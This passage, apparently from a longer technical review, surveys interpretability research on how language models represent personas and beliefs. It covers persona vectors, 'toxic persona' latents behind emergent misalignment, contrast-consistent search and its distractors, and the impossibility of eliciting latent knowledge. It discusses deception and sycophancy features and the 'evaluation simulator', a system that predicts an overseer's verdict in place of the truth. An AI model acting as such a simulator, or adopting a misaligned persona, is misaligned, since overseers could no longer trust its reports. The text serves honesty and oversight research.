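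Zhu and colleagues regard the observer's view as the model's own belief. But the pitcher exists only in the story, so the probe shows what the model represents as true within the story, not what it would act on outside it. The protagonist's view is a clearer example of a belief that the model attributes to someone else. The same direction works in stories about different people, so the model may need only one feature for "the protagonist would agree", rather than a separate feature for what each protagonist, such as Noor, believes.

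### Features for traits and personas

Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing the activations of these latents influenced what the model wrote. They warn against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without telling any lies. A latent for deception might be active because the model is processing a spy novel. To show that the latent is involved in the model's own lies, researchers would need to find it active when the model deceives someone and show that removing it makes the model more honest.

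Researchers can also look for a particular trait directly. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations from responses that show the trait and those from responses that don't. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. The book also describes later work that used ten such vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, with researchers adding vectors together to control several traits at once.

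Some features seem to represent a whole character instead of a trait. The best-known example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes an SAE trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base model. One latent steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. In the training data, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Among prompts meant to get around safety training, it was most active on those that tried to change the assistant's character. The researchers therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent and concluded that it represents a simulated character with consistent traits.

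This is good evidence of an agent-like feature that affects behaviour, but it is less clear that the model stores the character as a unit. As with "blue square", the SAE could have learned one latent for a common mixture of separate features, such as cruelty, contempt and vulgarity.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found several features of this kind in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around safety training, and it weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features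 and found many stories about villains and domination. So features that can produce the model's own behaviour may come from descriptions of other agents.

### Stored and composed characters

How many agent-like features a model has depends mainly on how it represents characters. It could have a separate feature for each one, or build characters from a small number of shared traits. Suppose there are ten independent traits with two values each, such as honest or deceptive and cautious or rash. They describe 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different characters. If each trait has a direction tᵢ, the vector for a character is

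h = ±t₁ ± t₂ ± … ± t₁₀

The signs depend on the character. The model then has ten features, although someone who tested one character at a time might report 1,024 features. These characters would fit into ten dimensions without superposition.

If characters are composed from ten trait directions that are at right angles and equally long, two characters who differ in one trait have vectors with a cosine of 0.8. A probe for one character would then also respond to many others. If each character instead has a separate random direction in a space of width 4,096, the cosine would typically be only about 0.016, no matter how similar the characters are.

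If a model represents characters only as sums of trait vectors, the traits of different characters can be mixed up when several characters are present. Suppose a scene has a kind, foolish character and a cruel, clever one. Their trait vectors have the same sum as those of a kind, clever character and a cruel, foolish one, so the sum doesn't determine who has which trait. A model can avoid this by keeping the traits at different tokens, such as each character's name, or by having separate features for the protagonist's traits and the speaker's. Storing each character as its own feature would also avoid the problem, so a model might do this for a few important characters and compose the rest from traits.

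### The size of persona space

*The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how models represent characters. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. The researchers then averaged the activations over the responses in which the model took on the role, which gave a vector for that role. They averaged responses in which the model still called itself an AI separately from those in which it didn't, so some roles have two vectors.

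They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions, called components, that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The table shows how many components account for 70% of the variation between roles. The last two columns give the number of characters those components could describe if each had only two or three possible values.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% | Characters with 2 values | Characters with 3 values |
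|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 256 | 6,561 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 524,288 | 1.2 billion |

The real components vary continuously, so the number of characters a model can distinguish depends on how precisely it reads them. Gemma would need to distinguish at least five values of each of its four components to give all 275 roles different combinations.

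In all three models, the component that accounts for the most variation runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary assistant character is near one end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation for this character minus the average for the other roles, and showed by steering that it affects the models' behavior. Moving Qwen away from the assistant made it claim to have lived a human life. When playing an economist, for example, it said it was born in São Paulo instead of saying that Alibaba had developed it. When prompts assigned a harmful persona, keeping the activations from moving too far from the assistant reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

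One axis isn't enough to describe a character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant along that one axis, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon, so the two roles must also differ along some other direction.

Other analyses have found that characters share a few dimensions. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and needed only four to seven components for 70% of the variation. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compared how the main components order different personas across the layers of two smaller models, and found average rank correlations between about 0.70 and 0.85. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) examined eight personas that a model may adopt while reasoning, such as an explorer. Their effective rank would be 8 if eight directions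 mattered equally and 1 if a single direction dominated. It was between 1.85 and 3.74, depending on the model.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) concludes from Lu and colleagues' results that the seemingly unlimited range of characters is variation along a handful of dimensions. It also suggests that characters mostly share the same circuits, and that persona vectors adjust how these circuits work. This is plausible, but the measurements don't rule out a separate feature for each character.

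To see why, suppose each of the 275 roles has a vector with two parts. One part lies in four dimensions shared by all roles and accounts for 70% of the vector's squared length. The other lies along a direction unique to that role. Four components would then account for 70% of the variation, as in Gemma, even though the model has 275 role-specific features, and reaching 90% would take more than 180 further components. Effective rank has a similar weakness. If eight vectors all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their effective rank is only about 2.9 by one common formula, even though each has a part that the others lack.

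A better test would remove the shared dimensions from a role vector and check whether steering with the remainder still produces that role on new questions. If the remainder of a pirate vector still makes the model talk like a pirate, the model represents something specific to pirates that the shared dimensions don't cover.

The list of roles also limits the result. Another language model helped write it, and Lu and colleagues expect that it misses some dimensions of character. They tested no reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models or frontier models. On ordinary chat data, the components of persona space accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the content and grammar of the responses, but some of it could reflect opinions.

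The biggest problem with using this result to count beliefs is that Lu and colleagues averaged over many questions. A character might have an unusual opinion about vaccines that affects its answer to just one of the 240 questions. A feature for this opinion would contribute only 1/240 of its strength to the role's average vector. The variation depends on squared strength, of which only about 1/58,000 would remain. A model could have separate features for thousands of such opinions, and they would hardly show up in persona space. The low number of dimensions is therefore evidence about characters' general manner and identity, but only weak evidence about their beliefs.

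A model that can express thousands of opinions doesn't need a stored feature for each person who holds them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model has to predict what else the author believes, although few if any authors in its training data hold this view. The model starts with no fixed set of beliefs and uses the context to narrow down what the author is likely to believe. A single feature for "the author would agree with this" could then serve for every author, if the model computes its value separately for each text.

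## What a search for the model's own beliefs picks up

To find out what a model takes to be true, a researcher can train a probe on statements labelled true or false. But people can only label statements whose truth they know, and the probe may learn their mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction in activation space along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. CCS often finds a direction that separates true answers from false ones, but other features can meet the same condition, including features that represent what someone else believes.

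### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The model reads both texts, and the researcher records the activation vectors h⁺ and h⁻ at their last tokens.

One obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the h⁺ vectors from each h⁺, and the average of all the h⁻ vectors from each h⁻. A simplified model shows what this normalisation leaves. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part c for the question, a part ℓ for the answer word and a part t for truth. For a question whose correct answer is yes,

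h⁺ = c + ℓ + t

h⁻ = c − ℓ − t

If the correct answer is no, t changes sign in both lines. When the correct answer is yes for half of the questions, the truth parts average to zero, so subtracting the averages removes ℓ but leaves t. The difference between the two normalised vectors is 2t if the correct answer is yes and −2t if it is no.

The probe turns each normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Burns and colleagues call these numbers p⁺ and p⁻ and train the probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

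consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, which gives a confidence term of 0.25. If only the confidence term were used, the probe could output 0 for everything, but the consistency term would then be 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of only 0.01.

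The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, but they also describe a way to decide without labels, using conjunctions. If half of a set of unrelated statements are true, for example, only a quarter of the statements of the form "A and B" are true, so the end where fewer conjunctions fall should mean "true".

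Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets.

| Method | Uses labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | No | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, calibrated | No | 67.2% |
| Main direction of the differences within pairs | No | 70.1% |
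| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

Calibration here means shifting the threshold so that the model gives each answer half of the time. This alone accounts for about half of CCS's advantage over the model's unadjusted answers. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* similarly argues that when probes outperform the models they read, it is largely because the probes are better calibrated from seeing many examples of a task. It describes hidden knowledge as an unlikely explanation.

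Better evidence comes from a test with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which reduced the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS apparently detected something other than the answer the model was about to give. It is less clear that the model knew the right answers and was imitating wrong ones, because starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

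The method in the third row of the table is principal component analysis of the differences between normalised vectors. It ignores both terms of the CCS loss but does almost as well as CCS, as Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023. This suggests that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs. The result is a problem for the original motivation for CCS, which was Burns and colleagues' argument that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation.

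### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let g be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. Then

consistency term = [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0

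confidence term = (the smaller of g and 1 − g)² = 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe answers every question by counting letters.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be turned into a probe for any other property without changing the loss. They first corrected an asymmetry in the confidence term, which rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1. If a probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", both terms of the corrected loss are 0.01. Subtracting each reading from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the probe's answer but leaves both terms at 0.01. Doing this for the right selection of questions can produce any list of answers.

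These proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show that a linear probe can compute these functions or that training would find them. On the training questions, though, a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers. With 600 questions and a model width of 4,096, linear algebra guarantees a direction for every possible list of answers that includes at least one yes and one no, unless the activation vectors have some special relationship. The loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Most of these directions would do badly on new questions. The serious alternatives to truth are properties that the model represents in a suitable form.

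For the loss to be low, the reading has to reverse when the answer word changes. A direction that only detects a property of the question gives the same reading for both texts in a pair, so its loss is at least 0.2. Truth meets the requirement because it depends on whether the answer word matches the correct answer, and a person's opinion meets it because it depends on whether the word matches what that person would say. Any arbitrary code, such as "yes if the question has an even number of letters", also meets it.

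An arbitrary code of this kind may sound too contrived for a model to represent. But Hänni and colleagues' result about random layers suggests that a model could represent some by accident. If a linear readout can recover two features A and B as well as "A and B", it can also recover "exactly one of A and B", because

exactly one of A and B = A + B − 2(A and B)

The result holds only when few features are active at once, so it doesn't guarantee a readable direction for every arbitrary code. But it does mean that a model could have such a direction without using it.

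### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. Most of their experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it contrast pairs built from film reviews, with each review labelled positive in one copy and negative in the other. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well.

Next, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two simpler methods, principal component analysis and a clustering method, mostly separated the banana pairs from the shed pairs. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs with different random starting weights, but a substantial number of its probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. The reviews' sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less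 prominent than the random words.

Real data rarely contain such a distraction, so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a person's opinion. They introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they stated at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods now mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, a smaller Google model, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several.

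This experiment shows that a probe can follow an opinion in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may only detect whether the words for Alice's opinion and the final answer are the same, which is possible without knowing who Alice is.

In a third experiment, the model had to choose between two topics for a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give on new texts about companies and the correct answer on other texts. Simple word matching can't explain this, since the prompt didn't include her answer to the new text.

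The experiments come closest to finding a character's belief here, but the evidence is limited. The two simpler methods usually gave the correct topic even for companies, and so did CCS on the T5 model trained to follow instructions. On T5-11B, the probe seemed mostly to detect whether the text was about a company. A probe could also reproduce Alice's answers by combining the correct answer with a feature for companies, even if no single feature in the model represents her answer.

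Farquhar and colleagues also tried different instructions with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsupervised methods were more accurate when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and research it carefully. Farquhar and colleagues object that such details shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. This seems too strong, because Burns and colleagues say their method needs a model that actively evaluates whether the text is true, and an instruction to be careful may cause it to do so. But the result still leaves researchers with no principled way to choose the prompt.

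Other researchers had already raised similar doubts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy, and Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. In a summary of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimate a chance of over 95% that CCS will not be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and a 70% chance that the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency will not be.

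### Few belief-like features or many?

Burns had anticipated that CCS might find someone else's belief. In late 2022, shortly after the paper, he argued that this problem was solvable because a model would consistently represent only a few belief-like features. It might represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true, but it would rarely represent whether Bill Gates would call it true unless the prompt asked about him.

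Researchers could then find all of these features, for example by searching repeatedly for a consistent feature that is uncorrelated with the ones already found. Burns expected to find between two and eight candidates, and thought that even about 1,000 might be manageable. To pick out the model's own belief, he suggested using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%.

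Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the candidates would be few. Their reply cites Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition and can be set out in five steps:

1. A language model can represent many features.
2. Features for the beliefs of many different people and groups would help it predict text.
3. It therefore probably has many such features.
4. These features are as consistent as the model's own belief.
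5. A search for consistent features may therefore return any of them, and nobody can list them all and identify the right one.

There is fairly good evidence that language models can represent more features than they have dimensions, since researchers have found more reproducible directions than dimensions even in GPT-2. A lack of space is therefore not a reason to expect few belief-like features, but superposition is not evidence that there are many.

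The argument therefore depends mostly on usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues mention superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Information about these beliefs would help a model predict text from the internet. However, the model could store the information as facts about each group and use a single feature for "the writer would agree", much like the one direction that served for all of Zhu and colleagues' protagonists. It could also have a separate feature for each group, but the usefulness of the information isn't enough to show that it does.

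A search is also unlikely to pick up a feature that is inactive on most of the researcher's questions. Suppose a model has a separate feature for the beliefs of astrologers, and only 10% of the questions activate it. On the other 90%, a probe for this feature gives the same reading to both texts in a pair, so its average loss is at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A feature for truth or for the writer's opinion would have a much lower loss if it were active on every question. A model could therefore store thousands of narrow belief-like features, while only a handful of features would be serious candidates in any one search. This supports Burns's expectation, at least for questions on a wide range of topics.

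CCS can return the wrong belief even if only one other feature competes with the model's own belief. If a model has one feature for its own belief and one for what the writer would say, both are active on every question and CCS may find either. A model could also have only the feature for the writer, in which case the candidates include no belief of its own. Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that CCS can return the wrong belief is therefore much safer than their claim that there are too many candidates to list.

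The claim that other people's beliefs are equally consistent is right for simple negation, since few people would answer both yes and no to a clear question. A search with stricter requirements, such as never rating "A and B" more likely than A, could exclude a feature that represents the beliefs of someone with contradictory opinions, but not the beliefs of someone who is consistently wrong. It might also exclude the model's own beliefs, because we have no guarantee that they obey the laws of probability.

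Burns's search for uncorrelated features is most likely to miss the features that are hardest to tell apart, because those features are highly correlated. Suppose half of the questions have the answer yes, and an expert's opinion matches the truth on 95% of the yes questions and 95% of the no questions. The correlation between the expert's opinion and the truth is then 0.9, so after finding either one, the search would skip the other.

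His final test works best if the only competing feature is one for ordinary human opinion. It can't rule out a feature for what a very confident person would say. Burns saw a related problem with a feature for what a misaligned AI would say, and suggested looking for signs that the simulated AI represents when it is lying. The test also assumes that a reading of 50% means uncertainty, which may not hold. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Fry and colleagues in which a modified version of CCS became more accurate even though its probabilities clustered around 50%.

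### How many labels would pick out the right feature?

If researchers had a complete list of candidates, they could use questions with known answers to choose among them. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any model. Suppose the list contains the feature for truth and k rivals. Each rival agrees with the truth on a fraction a of questions, independently of the other rivals and from one question to the next. The researcher discards every feature that disagrees with any of n correct labels. On average, the number of rivals left is

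k × aⁿ

An unrelated feature matches a yes-or-no label half of the time. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million features. If all of them were unrelated, about one (16 million/2²⁴) would still match a set of 24 labels by chance.

| Rivals | Agreement with the truth | Labels needed to leave about one rival | Labels needed for at most a 1% chance of any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 50% | 24 | 31 |
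| 10 | 95% | 45 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 135 | 225 |
| 1 million | 95% | 270 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 688 | 1,146 |
| 1 | 100% where labels exist | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The rivals' similarity to the truth matters much more than how many there are. Going from 10 rivals to a million, all with 95% agreement, raises the number of labels needed from 45 to 270. The 24 labels that remove nearly all of the 16 million unrelated features would leave about 292 of the 1,000 rivals that agree with the truth 95% of the time.

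Researchers could use fewer labels by choosing the questions well. If half of the remaining candidates give the wrong answer to a question, labeling it removes that half, so ten such questions would reduce 1,024 candidates to one. This supports Burns's view that 1,000 candidates might be manageable, provided that someone knows the answers to questions on which the candidates differ.

Measurement errors increase the number of labels needed. Suppose each reading of a feature has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The truth feature then matches 90% of the labels, and a rival that agrees with the truth on 95% of questions matches 86%. The researcher can no longer discard a feature after one mistake and has to compare scores. Reducing the chance that such a rival outscores the truth feature by luck to about one in 1,000 takes roughly 1,250 labels, instead of 135.

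In a real model, the rivals' errors would not be independent. Features for the beliefs of similar groups might share the same misconceptions, so one label could remove all of those features or none. A dictionary may also lack a latent for the model's own belief, in which case the best-scoring candidate must be something else.

The last row of the table is the most important. Suppose one feature tracks what is true and another tracks what the best-informed people would say. The two differ only on questions that those people get wrong or can't answer. If the same people provide the labels, no number of labels can show which feature tracks the truth. This problem would arise even without superposition, in a model with only two features, each with its own dimension.

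### Attempts to narrow the search

One can also try to remove the distractions rather than add labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference within pairs, the answer word, and implicitly relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. One remedy is to sort the pairs into groups and subtract each group's averages. In the experiment with random words, the banana pairs would form one group and the shed pairs another. The random word is the same within each group, so subtracting the averages removes its effect and leaves the effect of truth.

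The same procedure would remove Alice's opinion if the prompt states it, because one could group the pairs by what she said. It would not work in the example where Alice lies about companies, because her answers within that group change with the correct answer and no average captures them. Grouping can therefore remove a fixed distraction, but not another person's belief that varies from question to question much as the truth does.

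A causal test could exclude features that the model doesn't use, but it selects whatever features drive the model's answers. If the model answers by predicting what a user would accept, the test will select a feature for the user's opinion. CCS was meant to find beliefs that may differ from what the model says, and when they do differ, a feature's effect on the answer is poor evidence that the feature represents the belief.

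Supervised probes have done fairly well in experiments where researchers control how a model's answers differ from what it can work out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Probes trained on easy questions often worked on harder ones, and probes trained in contexts where the model was truthful often worked in contexts where it was not. This is encouraging because the probes did more than repeat the model's answers. The result is weaker evidence about questions that no person can answer, since the researchers needed the correct answers to score the probes. They also added the systematic errors after the models had learned to represent the facts, so the correct answer may have been unusually easy for a probe to detect.

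A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidates, but it can't add information about truth, because it computes its latents from the same activation vector that an ordinary probe reads. A probe on a good latent might still need fewer labels or generalise better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using tasks with few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of data. Probes on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent better than probes on latents did.

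These comparisons cover many kinds of property, not only belief, and a better dictionary might change the result. For now, they give little reason to expect a dictionary to find the model's own belief where a probe fails. Absorption could make that belief even harder to find if the latent for truth is inactive whenever a more specific latent covers the same statement.

More recent tests of unsupervised methods are not very encouraging either. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three problems likely to arise in realistic use, and tested both unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions before being applied to hard ones. Combining several predictors, or combining unsupervised training with training on easy questions, sometimes helped, but no technique reliably did well on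 all three problems.

### An impossibility result and its assumptions

One could also train the model itself to report what it believes. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The difficult cases are questions about things the developers can't observe, because they can't check those answers during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

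Friedl and colleagues describe the world as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A question asks for the value of one variable. An answer is honest if it gives the value the AI system considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. But Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers might seem to be a solution.

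However, another strategy earns the same reward. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the two strategies give identical answers. They differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the engineer's verdict an evaluation simulator.

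Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A second theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Honest answers then lose reward whenever the evaluator is wrong, so every system that performs optimally under all conditions is the evaluation simulator.

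A researcher who uses labels to select a feature can also end up with one that tracks what the labellers believe instead of what is true. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 labels are wrong because of a common misconception. A feature that tracks the labellers' beliefs will match all 1,000 labels, while one that tracks the truth will match only 980. If the researcher picks the feature with the highest score, it will be the one that tracks the labellers' beliefs, and collecting more labels with the same misconception makes this more certain.

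The main theorem follows fairly directly from the assumption of indifference. If two systems do equally well and the method favours neither, it may produce either. This rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on the system's behaviour, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest result is. Actual training methods aren't indifferent, because gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others. It might favour honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than predicting an evaluator's mistakes, or favour the simulator if the model has already learned to predict people's judgments from text.

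Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the developers and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. A superhuman system might not have any variable that corresponds to the question, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be then.

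The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training. A probe for the system's own belief could distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator even if both give the same answers. But to build that probe, researchers would first have to separate the system's belief from its prediction of what the evaluator believes, without relying on the evaluator's labels.
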